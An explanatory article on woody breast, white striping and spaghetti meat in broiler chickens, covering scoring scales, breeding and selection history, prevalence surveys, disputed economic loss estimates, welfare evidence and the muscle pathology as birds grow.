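# Woody breast and white striping in modern broiler chickens

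## What are woody breast and white striping, and how are broilers bred?

Woody breast and white striping are noninfectious muscle diseases (myopathies) in broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat and usually send to slaughter at five to nine weeks old. Both affect the pectoralis major, the large outer breast muscle sold as breast fillet. They became common in the 2010s, after several decades in which breeding companies had selected chickens for fast growth and large breasts.

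A normal chicken breast fillet is soft and bends anywhere along its length. White striping is visible as white, fatty lines along the muscle fibres, ranging from a few thin lines on part of the fillet to thick lines all over it. Woody breast, which many papers call wooden breast, makes parts of the fillet feel hard. In mild cases the hard areas are mainly at the end nearest the bird's neck, and in severe cases the whole fillet is rigid. Fillets with woody breast are also often pale and may have spots of bleeding or some fluid on the surface.

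In spaghetti meat, a related defect of the same muscle, the fibres separate and the fillet falls apart into soft strands. A fillet can have one of these defects or several at once. Deep pectoral myopathy, a disease known for longer, affects the smaller muscle underneath.

In *Fillet Dimensions and Meat Quality Attributes Associated With Woody Breast in Broilers*, Mallmann, Tellez-Isaias and colleagues (2020) compared normal and woody fillets, using 206 fillets from male birds slaughtered at 57 days. One person scored all the fillets by hand, and the researchers then pressed a small flat probe into the front part of each. Normal fillets resisted with about 5 newtons of force and severely woody ones with about 15, roughly the weights of 0.5 kg and 1.5 kg. The severely woody fillets were also thicker (50 mm compared with 39 mm), slightly shorter and paler, and they lost 30% of their weight in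 cooking, compared with about 25% for normal fillets.

Much of the hardness goes away in storage. After freezing and thawing, a severely affected fillet in this experiment needed only 5.4 newtons of force, about as much as a fresh normal one. So a hardness score means little unless we know how fresh the meat was.

Chickens with woody breast or white striping show no clinical signs, according to the Merck Veterinary Manual. A trained person can feel woody breast through the skin of a live bird, but white striping is visible only after slaughter.

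Bailey, Souza and Avendano (2020), in *Characterising the Influence of Genetics on Breast Muscle Myopathies in Broiler Chickens*, describe a general consensus that affected fillets pose no concern for human health. All three work for Aviagen, a breeding company with an interest in that conclusion, but university researchers also describe the harm in terms of quality and money. Hoque, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Muscle Fiber Growth and the Emergence of Muscle Myopathies*, report that woody and striped meat has more fat and less protein, and that woody fillets are rubbery when cooked. The meat also holds water poorly. Tijare (2015), in *Meat Quality of Broiler Breast Fillets with White Striping and Woody Breast*, marinated and cooked fillets of different grades and found that those with severe forms of both defects absorbed the least marinade and lost the most weight in the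 oven.

### How people score the defects

Most studies grade severity from 0 to 3. Hoque and colleagues trace the usual scale for scoring woody breast by hand to Tijare's group at the University of Arkansas. Researchers grade white striping by how thick the stripes are and how much of the surface they cover. The scale for spaghetti meat is shorter. In the table below, the wording for woody breast follows Mallmann and colleagues, who used the Arkansas scale, and the wording for white striping and spaghetti meat follows Bailey and colleagues.

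| Score | Woody breast (by touch) | White striping (by eye) | Spaghetti meat (by eye) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flexible throughout | No stripes | Normal |
| 1 | Hard mainly at the front end, flexible elsewhere | Noticeable stripes on part of the fillet | Less than half of the fillet affected |
| 2 | Hard throughout, with some flexibility from the middle to the tail | Extensive stripes over the surface | More than half affected |
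| 3 | Extremely hard and rigid from front end to tail tip | Extensive, very thick stripes | (not used) |

These scales vary between studies. Aviagen's own scale for woody breast also runs from 0 to 3, but it is based on the number and extent of hard spots. One small spot scores 1, several score 2, and hardness across the whole muscle scores 3. *The genetic basis of pectoralis major myopathies in modern broiler chicken lines* (Bailey, Watson and colleagues, 2015), an earlier Aviagen study, used only three categories for woody breast and four for white striping. A "moderate" fillet in one paper could therefore be "mild" in another, so when two studies report very different rates, the difference may partly reflect how they scored the fillets.

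### From the pedigree line to the farm

Broiler farmers get their chicks from the bottom of a breeding pyramid rather than breeding their own. A small number of companies, called primary breeders, control the top. One of them is Aviagen, whose Ross 308 and Ross 708 birds are among the most widely used broilers in the world and appear in many of the studies on these defects.

Breeding companies do all their selection in purebred populations called pedigree lines, which are at the top of the breeding hierarchy. A commercial broiler usually descends from four of these lines, which can be labeled A, B, C and D. The company first multiplies each line separately, through a generation of great-grandparents, to get enough birds. At the grandparent stage, it crosses A with B and C with D. Their offspring are the parent stock, and AB parents mate with CD parents to produce the broilers that farmers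 raise.

Birds that grow fast and carry a lot of meat tend to reproduce less well, so a company can select some lines for growth and others for egg production, then cross them. Crossed birds are also somewhat more vigorous than purebred ones, an effect geneticists call heterosis.

Changes at the top of the breeding pyramid reach many birds below. A hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a cock closer to 1,000, according to the University of Alberta, whereas a cow may have a single calf. Suppose that half of a hen's 120 chicks are female and that all of those females breed. One great-grandparent hen would then have 60 daughters in the grandparent generation and 3,600 granddaughters in the parent stock, which would lay the eggs for 432,000 broilers. The real numbers are lower because companies discard many birds along the way, but the calculation shows how a few elite flocks can supply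 a world market.

*Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues, 2023), a review written mostly by Aviagen staff, estimates that genetic changes take around four years to pass from pedigree selection to the farm. This lag applies to both mistakes and corrections. If a breeder discovers a fault in commercial birds and begins selecting against it the same day, farmers will wait about four years for the first effect.

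To select breeding birds, Aviagen's staff record over forty items on each pedigree bird, including weight, walking ability and blood oxygen level. Some traits can only be measured on a carcass, so the company slaughters siblings of the breeding candidates and examines those instead. For woody breast, staff feel the breast of every live candidate and also score its siblings' fillets. A statistical model then combines each bird's records with those of its relatives to produce an estimated breeding value for each trait, which is a prediction of what the bird will pass on.

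### What selection has changed since the 1950s

Comparing today's chickens with farm records from 1957 would not separate the effects of better genes from those of better feed, housing and medicine. Researchers therefore use control strains, which are flocks they have bred for decades without selecting for any trait. These birds are genetically similar to older chickens and can be raised alongside modern ones.

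Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi (2003), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers*, did this with a 1957 control strain and the Ross 308 of 2001. They fed each strain both a typical 1957 diet and a typical 2001 diet to separate the effect of genetics from that of feed. The table gives body weight at 42 days, with the feed conversion ratio in brackets. This ratio is the amount of feed a bird eats per unit of weight it gains, so lower is better.

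| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 control strain | 539 g (2.34) | 578 g (2.14) |
| Ross 308 of 2001 | 2,126 g (1.92) | 2,672 g (1.62) |

The modern strain on modern feed weighed five times as much as the old strain on old feed, a difference of 2,133 g, and most of that difference came from the strain. Changing only the strain added 1,587 g (74% of the difference) on the 1957 diet and 2,094 g (98%) on the 2001 diet. The two shares differ because the old strain gained almost no extra weight on the better feed. Their average, 86%, agrees with the 85 to 90% that poultry scientists usually attribute to genetics.

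The modern bird on modern feed reached 1,815 g in 32 days. The 1957 bird on its own diet would have needed 101 days and three times as much feed. Few birds of either strain died, though the 1957 strain had only about half as many deaths.

A later experiment at the University of Alberta added an intermediate strain. Researchers raised a 1957 strain, a 1978 strain and a 2005 Ross 308 on the same modern feed. At 56 days, the birds averaged 905 g, 1,808 g and 4,202 g, respectively.

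Besides weight, breeders selected for breast yield, which is breast meat as a percentage of the bird's weight. In the Alberta birds, the yield of the pectoralis major at six weeks was 79% higher in 2005 males than in 1957 males, and 85% higher in females. The experiment found no increase between the 1957 and 1978 strains, although the 1978 birds were twice as heavy, so the increase came between 1978 and 2005. This timing fits a change in how chicken was sold. In the early 1960s most American broilers were sold whole, but by 2005 only about one in nine were.

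The review *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* cites figures for breast muscle at five weeks of about 9% of body mass in a line unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in the Ross 708. A bird more than four times as heavy, with nearly twice the share of breast, has roughly eight times as much breast muscle at the same age. Hoque and colleagues, who use broilers from 1955 as their baseline, put the increase at tenfold.

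Weight at a given age may have increased more slowly since 2005. Hoque and colleagues give a 56-day weight of about 4.3 kg for the current Ross 308, only slightly more than the Alberta birds of 2005 reached. The comparison is rough because the Ross 308 weight is a breeder's published figure, while the Alberta weight was measured in a research flock.

### Heritability, genetic correlation and balanced breeding

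How fast a trait responds to selection depends on its heritability, which is the share of its variation, in a given population and environment, that is due to additive genetic differences. ("Additive" means the part of a gene's effect that parents pass on predictably.) Bailey and colleagues (2020) estimated a heritability of 0.40 for breast yield in one Aviagen line with an average yield of 28.9%. If a breeder picks parents from this line that average 31.9%, three points above the line's average, the expected gain in their chicks is 0.40 × 3, or 1.2 points, for an average yield of about 30.1%. The rest of the parents' advantage came mostly from circumstances they do not pass on.

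Heritability concerns the differences between birds within one population, so a trait can have low heritability even when genes strongly control it. If all the birds of a line carry the same genes for a trait, for example, its heritability in that line is zero. When heritability is low, breeders will make slow progress by selecting among the birds they have.

Selecting for one trait can also change others. The genetic correlation measures how far the inherited influences on two traits coincide, on a scale from -1 to 1. Neeteson and colleagues give the example of body weight and leg defects, which had a genetic correlation of 0.24 in one set of Aviagen's pedigree birds. Because the correlation is positive, genes that make a bird heavier also tend to make its legs worse, and a breeder who selected only for weight would slowly produce lamer chickens. But the correlation is far enough below 1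 that many families are heavy and have sound legs.

Balanced breeding, which selects on production, health and quality traits together, relies on birds that do well on traits that tend to conflict. If weight and leg health were unrelated, a quarter of all birds would be better than average on both. With an unfavorable correlation of 0.24 and normally distributed breeding values, the share falls to about 21%, which still leaves plenty of candidates. If the unfavorable correlation were 1, there would be none, and the breeder would have to give up one trait to improve the other. Even at 0.24, each trait improves more slowly than it would under selection for that trait alone, because a bird chosen for both will rarely be the very best on either.

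Early broiler breeders selected mostly for production. Breeding companies have widened their goals over the last four decades, and a survey cited by Neeteson and colleagues found that by 2013 welfare traits made up 18% to 33% of the total weighting, depending on the company. As their own evidence that selecting for this wider set of goals works, Neeteson and colleagues use Aviagen's records for 2005 to 2022. Within any single year, the heavier birds still had genetically weaker legs, but the population's averages for both weight and leg strength rose from year to year.

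## When did the defects appear, how common are they and whom do they harm?

White striping seems to have first appeared in the scientific literature in 2009, when a group including Casey Owens of the University of Arkansas published a two-page report on striped broiler fillets. Larger studies followed in 2012 and 2013. In one, Italian researchers examined 28,000 fillets at a commercial plant and found stripes on 12%, according to *Declining nutritional value of factory farmed chicken*, a paper by the animal welfare campaign group Compassion in World Farming.

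Reports of woody breast began slightly later. An Auburn University newsletter for chicken processors ran an article on it in 2013, with a question mark after the name. *Genetic basis and identification of candidate genes for wooden breast* (Lake, Dekkers and Abasht, 2021) credits Sihvo and colleagues in Finland with the first description in the scientific literature, in 2014. Spaghetti meat, previously called "mushy breast", became a recognised defect in 2015, according to Hoque and colleagues. In 2016, *Oxidative Stress and Metabolic Perturbations in Wooden Breast Disorder in Chickens* listed cases of woody breast from the United States, Finland, Italy and Brazil, but noted that nobody had yet documented its frequency well.

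### New or newly noticed?

White striping existed before researchers began studying it. Barbut (2022), in *Understanding The Woody Breast Syndrome and Other Myopathies in Modern Broiler Chickens*, writes that people used to see it mostly in old laying hens, and Hoque and colleagues also mention turkeys. The stripes later appeared in broilers only 30 to 50 days old. *Wooden breast and white striping*, a comparison of three poultry companies, states that people had known of both defects for some time before reporting them, but it cites a 2018 review for this rather than an earlier record from a farm or slaughterhouse.

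Processors are less likely to have overlooked woody breast for long, because a fresh, severely woody fillet is about three times as stiff as a normal one. At a 2017 industry seminar covered by the trade news site WATTAgNet, Tara York of the feed-additive company AB Vista said food processors were complaining that hard fillets dulled their cutting equipment.

Scientists were also examining breast muscle before 2010. M. Petracci and C. Cavani, who worked on the Italian survey of white striping, co-wrote a 2006 paper on how often deep pectoral myopathy occurred in roasters, which are chickens raised to a heavier weight. That disease affects a different muscle, so the paper doesn't prove that the fillets were normal, but researchers studying it would probably have noticed if many fillets were hard and bulging.

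Most likely, some broilers had faint stripes well before 2009, but severe woody breast became common only shortly before the first reports. This is hard to check because researchers can only count a defect once it has been defined.

The size of the rise after 2009 is also uncertain. Compassion in World Farming compares the Italian figure of 12% with a 2014 survey that found stripes on 43% of fillets. But the later survey included both medium and heavy birds, and found more striping in a high-yield hybrid than in a standard one. Some of the increase could therefore come from differences in the birds surveyed, and some from closer attention to faint stripes.

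### How common are they?

For *Prevalence of breast muscle myopathies (spaghetti meat, woody breast, white striping)*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed two processing plants in Ontario between May 2019 and March 2020. They scored 250 fillets from each of 37 flocks, 9,250 in all. The same two people scored every fillet at the conveyor belt, before the plants sorted any meat.

Only 3.3% of the fillets had no woody breast, white striping or spaghetti meat, and 85% had at least two of these defects. Woody breast appeared in 82%, but just 11.8% were severe. White striping appeared in 96%, nearly all of it mild and none of it severe. Spaghetti meat appeared in 36%.

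The table compares these results for woody breast with figures from other flocks. The data for Tijare's research flock come from Hoque and colleagues, and the data for the Finnish flock come from Che and colleagues.

| Source | Birds | Any woody breast | Most severe grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Ontario flocks, 36 to 43 days, 2.4 kg on average | 82% | 12% |
| Lake and colleagues | Commercial crossbreds, 7 weeks, 3.5 kg on average | 79% | 2% |
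| Tijare | Research flock, 6 weeks | 96% | 20% |
| Sihvo and colleagues | Finnish flock, 3.6 kg on average | 65% | 12% |
| Hoque and colleagues | Commercial broilers, 35 days | 31% | not given |

Estimates of how common the defects are depend most on whether researchers count mild cases. Lake and colleagues scored 1,193 birds on a scale from 0 to 4 that was unusually sensitive to mild signs. They found some woody breast in 79% of the birds, but only 2.1% scored 4, and they write that woody breast scored 1 or 2 has little effect on the meat.

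The grading scale also affects how many cases are counted as severe. Lake and colleagues' birds were over a kilogram heavier than the Ontario birds, so we would expect severe cases to be more common among them, but they were far less common. A likely reason is that the Ontario researchers used only three grades and called a fillet severe if it was markedly firm throughout. The top grade of a five-point scale is probably harder to reach.

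Age has a strong effect on woody breast, even within one experiment. *Impact of sample size of birds processed per pen in research settings* (Maynard, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tabulates results from earlier trials. In one of these, researchers examined 12 male birds from each pen at 38 days and 12 more at 47 days. The share with no woody breast fell from 65% to 7%, and the share with a score above 1 rose from 2% to 20%. A company that slaughters its birds at five weeks will therefore see much less woody breast than one that keeps them for seven.

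Older birds are also heavier, and weight seems to matter independently of age. *Monitoring of white striping and wooden breast cases* found white striping in all but four of 183 male Ross 308 birds. At six weeks, woody breast was present only in birds with a carcass above 2.5 kg. Within a narrow range of weights, though, the effect is small. In Ontario, the odds of woody breast were 1.23 times as high in the heaviest third of flocks as in the lightest third, which would raise a rate of 80% to about 83%. *Differential Expression of Myogenic and Calcium Signaling-Related Genes in Broilers* (Marciano, Ibelli and colleagues, 2021) found white striping in 87% of 168 male broilers at 42 days. The striped birds weighed almost the same as the normal ones (2.89 kg compared with 2.85 kg).

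In most surveys, both defects are more common in males. Lake and colleagues found woody breast in 87% of males and 71% of females. Barbut reports severe white striping in 43% of males and 18% of females, but adds that newer data show more striping in females than in males of the same weight. The higher rates in males may therefore be mostly due to their size.

Rates also differ between strains. Barbut cites rates of severe white striping of 5%, 35%, 5% and 16% in four commercial strains. The difference is even larger between commercial broilers and the purebred lines above them in the breeding pyramid. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work that reported woody breast rates below 0.4% in purebred lines.

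Results also vary with season and by chance. At the Ontario plant that the researchers visited all year, severe woody breast ranged from 9% of fillets in winter to 27% in spring. Using computer simulations, Maynard and colleagues found that examining only five birds from a pen could give an average woody breast score up to 45% away from the pen's true average, compared with an error of about 5% for body weight. Many feeding trials examine four to twelve birds per pen, so even a large difference between two such trials may be due to chance.

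About one bird in ten is a reasonable working figure for severe woody breast in commercial flocks. *Characterization of a novel chicken muscle disorder through differential gene expression* cites a 2014 figure of about 10% from Owens, and the Ontario and Finnish figures are close to it. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the defects have become rarer since. In 2026, Hoque and colleagues still took many of their figures from the Ontario survey, whose last fillets date from March 2020.

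### Where the loss estimates come from

Most papers on these defects begin by citing an annual loss of between $200 million and $1 billion. Barbut traces the lower figure to a 2016 review by Kuttappan and colleagues, who gave it as the loss to the American industry.

At the 2017 seminar, York reasoned that American companies produced 53 billion pounds of live chicken a year and that breast meat was 23% of that, so about 12 billion pounds of breast meat were at risk. She put the loss at more than $200 million. To calculate that loss from the 12 billion pounds, we would need to know what share of the meat was affected and how much value each affected pound lost. The report of York's talk gives neither, and describes the share as undetermined. Hoque and colleagues repeat the 12 billion pounds and the $200 million nine years later.

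A loss of $200 million is plausible. It equals less than 2 cents a pound across 12 billion pounds of meat, or about 17 cents a pound if the loss fell only on a badly affected tenth. A loss of $1 billion would require 83 cents per badly affected pound on the same assumption, or large indirect costs.

People also disagree about what the $200 million covers. York counted lost yield and said that unhappy customers would cost extra. *Woody breast in the poultry meat industry*, a trade article in Zootecnica International, attributes the same sum to several problems, including lost customer accounts.

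The larger figures have even less support, and they probably don't all come from one careful calculation. *Recent myopathies in broiler's breast meat fillets* (Barbut, 2019) puts the loss in the United States at more than $500 million a year and attributes this to "some industry reports". Barbut's later conference paper gives over $1 billion for the whole world, but the Ontario survey, which he co-authored, gives more than $1 billion a year for North America alone. *Proteomic analyses on chicken breast meat with white striping myopathy* (Kong, Owens and colleagues, 2024) also uses $1 billion as a global figure.

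*Nutritional Composition, Technological Quality, and Sensory Attributes of Chicken Breast Meat* cites a narrower estimate for Brazil. Zanetti and colleagues found that inspectors there condemned about 0.8% of chicken breasts because of woody breast and white striping, at a cost of up to $70,632 a day, or about $26 million a year if that maximum applied every day. The estimate covers only condemned meat, not fillets that companies sold for less.

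So the American loss is probably at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but no one seems to have measured it. The growth in the estimates from $200 million to $1 billion is not evidence that the problem got five times worse.

### How the money is lost, and by whom

Most of the direct loss comes from selling expensive breast meat in cheaper products. Plants divert severely affected fillets to nuggets, sausages and other ground products, and some of the meat ends up in pet food. They also spend money on sorting the fillets, by touch or with sensors, and on trimming off the worst parts.

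Severely woody fillets also lose more water when cooked. At the cooking losses Mallmann and colleagues measured, a company that cooks 100 kg of them would have 70 kg to sell, 7% less than the 75 kg it would get from normal fillets.

Grinding the meat doesn't fully solve this. In *Effect of Woody Breast Condition*, Caldas-Cueva, Maynard and colleagues (2020) made chicken deli loaves from different mixtures of fillets. Loaves made entirely from severely woody fillets, or from a mix of mildly and severely woody ones, lost more than 13% of their weight in cooking and came out smaller and uneven. The researchers concluded that processors could use woody meat in loaves only by mixing a fairly small share of it with normal fillets.

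White striping probably costs less per fillet, because much of the harm is to appearance. Owens's laboratory initially found little effect on texture or water loss, according to WATTAgNet's *White striping in broiler breast meat*, although other researchers later found higher cooking losses. In a 2012 study that Compassion in World Farming cites, 32% of people who saw striped fillets said they would probably not buy them and another 19% said they definitely would not. People may act differently in a shop, especially if every packet on the shelf has a few stripes.

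According to the same campaign paper, severely striped meat has 224% more fat than normal breast meat. The percentage makes the increase seem larger than it is because normal breast has very little fat. The share of calories from fat rises from 7% to 21%, which is a real change for someone who buys chicken breast because it is lean. But these figures apply to severe cases, which plants tend to keep out of the fresh meat trade. Moderately striped fillets are sold beside normal ones.

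The company that slaughters the birds usually bears the cost first, because it owns the fillet when someone finds the defect. If its sorting fails, the cost passes to companies that marinate or cook the meat, and to restaurants and shops. Some of the cost then returns to the slaughter company. The chief executive of a large American chicken company told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2016 that complaints from restaurants and retailers had forced the company to add quality checks. WATTAgNet reported that a fast-food chain had decided to buy only smaller birds.

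Primary breeders sell breeding stock, not fillets, so woody breast costs them money mainly if their customers switch to another strain or demand a better one. That pressure is real, but it comes later and less directly than the loss from a rejected truckload of meat.

### What happens to the birds

Birds with these defects usually look healthy, but there is some evidence that woody breast makes it harder for a chicken to move. *Blood Gas Disturbances and Disproportionate Body Weight Distribution in Broilers* cites earlier findings that affected birds have more trouble walking, move their wings less and more often get stuck on their backs.

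Evidence is mixed on whether woody breast is linked to poor walking. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) cites one study in which birds that walked poorly were more likely to have woody breast, and another that found no such link. The second study looked only at birds with slight problems, which scored 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 (normal walking) to 5 (unable to walk). Both results could be right if the link appears only in birds with serious difficulties. Even then, the link would not show that woody breast causes poor walking. Fast-growing, heavy birds are prone to both, so researchers would need to compare birds of the same weight and growth rate.

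Some broilers of nearly market age fall onto their backs, cannot right themselves and eventually die of heart and lung failure. Farmers call them "turtle chickens". Che, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of dorsal recumbency syndrome associated with woody breast in broiler flocks*, examined 33 of these birds and 31 controls from three commercial farms. They suspected that a woody breast muscle contracts too weakly to help the bird turn over. This comparison can test whether turtle chickens have worse breast muscles than other birds, but it cannot measure what share of birds with woody breast end up on their backs.

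That share must be small. In the Ontario survey of fillets, the typical flock lost 2.3% of its birds on the farm from all causes, while over 80% of the fillets had some woody breast. Even if every bird that died had the defect, about 97% of affected birds would have lived to slaughter. The risk could be much higher for the severe cases, which were about a tenth of the total.

The same survey complicates the claim in *Increased Expression of Lipid Metabolism Genes in Early Stages of Wooden Breast*, based on earlier work, that affected birds die more often. The odds of woody breast were 1.79 times as high in flocks with the fewest deaths as in flocks with the most. Deaths of affected birds before scoring would have too small an effect to explain this difference. If three more birds in every hundred died and all three had woody breast, the rate among survivors would fall from 84% by less than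 one percentage point, whereas an odds ratio of 1.79 corresponds to roughly the difference between 75% and 84%.

It seems more likely that well-run flocks grow faster and lose fewer birds. The result could also be partly due to chance, since the researchers screened 29 possible risk factors using only 37 flocks. Either way, a comparison between flocks cannot show whether a bird with woody breast is more likely to die than a healthy bird in the same flock.

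Evidence on pain is the weakest. Compassion in World Farming states in its paper's summary that these disorders cause pain and suffering, but later acknowledges that nobody had yet researched their specific effects on welfare, and argues that pain is a reasonable assumption given the extent of inflammation and muscle damage. Riber and Wurtz, reviewing the literature several years later, write that affected birds may experience muscle weakness and long-lasting discomfort but that evidence is lacking. The assumption seems reasonable for severe cases, in which a large muscle is inflamed and partly dead, but it is much less clear for the faint stripes that most broilers now have. A more direct test would be to give painkillers to birds with and without woody breast, matched for weight, and see whether the affected ones start to move more.

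## What happens inside the muscle as the disease develops?

The pectoralis major consists of long cells called muscle fibres, which lie side by side in bundles. Thin layers of connective tissue, made largely of the protein collagen, surround each fibre, each bundle and the whole muscle. Small blood vessels run between the fibres. In woody breast, some fibres die while others regrow, and over several weeks fat and scar tissue replace the lost muscle.

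Researchers usually have to kill a bird to examine its muscle closely. In a time-course study, they raise one flock and kill some of the birds at each age, so the results show how the flock changes but not how any one bird does. A bird that looked healthy when it was killed at 18 days might have developed woody breast by 35 days.

In *Evidence and role of phlebitis and lipid infiltration in the onset*, Papah, Brannick and colleagues (2017) used microscopy to examine birds every week for seven weeks. Zootecnica International's *Wooden Breast Disease*, a summary of the team's time-series work, reports 350 birds, all male. The birds came from a purebred line with a high breast yield, so purebred birds can develop the full disease, although some lines have very low rates.

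Sihvo, Lindén and colleagues examined 226 male broilers at six ages between 10 and 42 days, and studied muscle from 111 of them under a microscope (*Wooden breast myodegeneration of pectoralis major muscle over the growth period*). Sihvo's *Pathology of Wooden Breast Myopathy in Broiler Chickens* (2019) adds a second flock of 330 birds aged 15 to 49 days. *Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast* (2017) instead reports naked-eye examinations of birds from a starting group of 900 chicks of both sexes, 27 of which were killed three times a week from day 2 to day 46.

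### From hatching to slaughter

The table shows the earliest age at which these researchers saw each change.

| Change | First seen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inflamed small veins, with fat around them | Week 1 | Papah and colleagues |
| Breakdown of single fibres | Week 2 | Papah and colleagues |
| Hard spots in the muscle after death | Day 15 | Sihvo |
| Dying and regrowing fibres side by side | Day 15 to 18 | Sihvo |
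| Faint white stripes | Day 16 | *Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast* |
| Pinpoint bleeding on the surface; spaghetti meat | Day 18 | *Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast* |
| General inflammation in response to fibre damage | Week 3 | Papah and colleagues |
| Widespread fibre death, with fluid between the fibres | Week 4 | Papah and colleagues |
| Scar tissue in place of fibres | Week 5 | Papah and colleagues |

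These ages depend partly on when the researchers looked. Tasoniero, for example, first saw white striping at 25 days but had checked only once before, at 12 days.

The birds that Papah's team examined under the microscope at one week were dead, so nobody can know which of them would have developed woody breast. The review *Fibroadipogenic progenitors* says that the team took needle samples from living birds and found fat between the fibres at one week in those that later developed the disease. But the team's own summary mentions needle samples only from weeks 2 to 4, and only for measuring gene activity.

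Healthy birds can have the same early signs. Sihvo and colleagues found some fat around the blood vessels in every muscle they examined under the microscope, and at 18 and 24 days woody muscles had no more of it than normal ones. Nine birds whose muscles felt normal had immune cells gathered around their veins. In another experiment, chickens of an unselected 1950s strain had inflamed veins and slight fibre damage at every age from two to eight weeks. The damage grew steadily worse in three modern strains raised with them.

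Fibre damage probably begins when the birds are 12 to 15 days old. Sihvo inferred this from regrowing fibres seen at 15 and 18 days, which take a few days to appear after an injury. Hard spots appear at about the same time. In the first Finnish flock, none of the 46 birds killed at 10 days had a hard muscle, but 28% did at 18 days, 48% at 24 days and 73% at 35 days. The disease developed more slowly in the second flock, affecting 11% of birds at 19 days, 36% at 32 days and 54% at 43 days.

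Dying and regrowing fibres lie side by side at every stage of the disease. This means that fibres keep dying while the muscle is still replacing earlier ones. After a single injury, such as one very hot day, the damaged fibres would all be at about the same stage of repair.

Immune cells called macrophages surround the dying fibres and clear away the fragments. Others, called T cells, form dense cuffs around the small veins and sometimes invade the vein walls, but do not affect the arteries. Sihvo and colleagues found severe inflammation of this kind in 29 of 50 woody muscles and in none of 61 unaffected ones.

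Researchers disagree about whether the inflamed veins come before the damaged fibres. Papah and colleagues saw the veins change first. But Sihvo found ten woody muscles with normal veins, all from birds 18 or 24 days old, and fibres were already breaking down in some of these birds. One 18-day-old bird had badly inflamed veins but almost no fibre damage. The two changes are closely linked in older birds, but this doesn't show which one causes the other.

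By the fourth week the damage is widespread. Fluid collects between the fibres, and more fat and immune cells move in. From the fifth week, fibrosis (the replacement of working tissue by connective tissue) is clearly visible. *Gene expression profiling of the early pathogenesis of wooden breast disease* reports that genes involved in rebuilding connective tissue are already unusually active in affected muscle at three weeks.

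The damage is also visible without a microscope. In *Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast*, the first stripes were faint and lay at the head end, under the sheet of connective tissue that covers the muscle. They later thickened and spread over the whole surface. Bleeding began on the surface at 18 days and reached deep into the muscle by 21 days, and the first very pale muscle appeared at 23 days. The researchers had planned to continue for two weeks after day 46, but stopped because most of the remaining birds had such severe muscle damage that continuing seemed unethical.

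In that experiment, the researchers first felt woody breast in live birds at 42 days, but they hadn't checked by touch before then. *Characterization of a novel chicken muscle disorder through differential gene expression* gives about three weeks as the earliest age at which it can be felt.

Kawasaki, Iwasaki and colleagues (2018) followed individual birds in *Rapid growth rate results in remarkably hardened breast in broilers*. They took ten birds with very hard breasts and ten normal ones from a commercial farm at 19 days of age and raised them to 55 days. Five of the ten hard-breasted birds came to look exhausted and gained much less weight. Most birds with woody breast show no such signs, but these ten were unusually severe cases for their age.

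### Why the fillet turns hard

Scar tissue is the obvious explanation for the hardness. Velleman and Clark (2015), in *Histopathologic and Myogenic Gene Expression Changes Associated with Wooden Breast*, describe changes that would produce tightly packed collagen fibres with many cross-links, the chemical bonds that tie fibres together and make collagen stiff and tough. They also found that two commercial lines responded differently to muscle damage, and suggest that the disease may not develop the same way in every line.

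The muscle hardens before it scars. Sihvo and colleagues found no fibrosis in any of the woody muscles they examined at 18 and 24 days, although eight of these were already markedly hard, so something other than scarring must have stiffened them.

Water is the most likely candidate. Moderately and severely damaged muscles usually have fluid between the fibres, and there are signs of extra water inside the fibres too. In *Pectoral Vessel Density and Early Ultrastructural Changes in Broiler Chicken Wooden Breast*, Sihvo, Airas and colleagues used an electron microscope to examine muscle from nine 22-day-old birds. They chose fibres that still looked intact and measured the sarcoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes that stores calcium inside the fibre. Its channels were typically up to 100 nanometres wide in unaffected muscle and 200 to 300 in hard areas, with some as wide as 600. These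 channels widen when too much water enters a cell.

Preparing a sample can also make these membranes swell, but the researchers treated all nine birds' samples in the same way, so preparation alone would not explain why the hard areas were more swollen. A bigger weakness is that the experiment had only three birds in each group. It also didn't measure how much the swelling hardened the muscle, so the idea that extra fluid stiffens a muscle enclosed in a tight sheath remains a reasonable inference.

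Changes in stored fillets suggest that both explanations are partly right. When Mallmann and colleagues froze and thawed severely woody fillets, the fillets lost about two thirds of their resistance to pressing. Freezing bursts cells and lets water escape but should leave most of the collagen in place, so collagen probably contributes little to how firm a fresh fillet feels when pressed. Refrigerated fillets also soften to the touch over several days. After two to five days, however, the head end of a severely woody fillet still takes more force to cut than the same part of a normal one, which collagen would explain.

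Woody fillets have both more swelling and more scar tissue, so the composition of the meat doesn't show how much each contributes to the hardness. *Evaluation via Supervised Machine Learning of the Broiler Pectoralis Major* lists extra moisture, collagen and fat among the features of woody fillets. Swelling probably accounts for the hardness of young birds' muscles and much of the firmness of fresh fillets from older birds, with scar tissue adding toughness from about the fifth week.

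### Why the head end and the surface suffer most

Woody breast is often described as starting at the head end and spreading towards the tail, which fits most mild cases at slaughter. In the first Finnish flock, though, the earliest hard spots were mostly at the tail end.

| Age | Hard only at the tail end | Hard only at the head end | Hard throughout or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 8 | 4 | 1 |
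| 24 days | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 35 to 42 days | 0 | 29 | 41 |

Perhaps the patches at the tail end soon spread to the whole muscle, while those at the head end started later or grew more slowly. Some of the early patches may also have healed. Because each bird in the table was examined only once, the counts fit either explanation.

By slaughter age, the head end of the breast muscle is clearly worse, with harder tissue and more scarring. It is also the thickest part, and thickness seems to matter. In *Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast*, birds with thicker breast muscles were more likely to have advanced damage, while those with longer or wider muscles were less likely to, after the researchers adjusted for the birds' other measurements.

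The researchers suggest that the muscle outgrows the sheath around it, so pressure builds up and squeezes the blood vessels. The first bleeding appeared near the tip of the breastbone, where the sheath was visibly stretched. They also cite 1970s experiments on deep pectoral myopathy, in which cutting the sheath around the smaller breast muscle kept its blood supply from failing. But they measured the larger muscle's size, not the pressure inside it. Damaged muscles also swell, so the disease could have caused some of the extra thickness.

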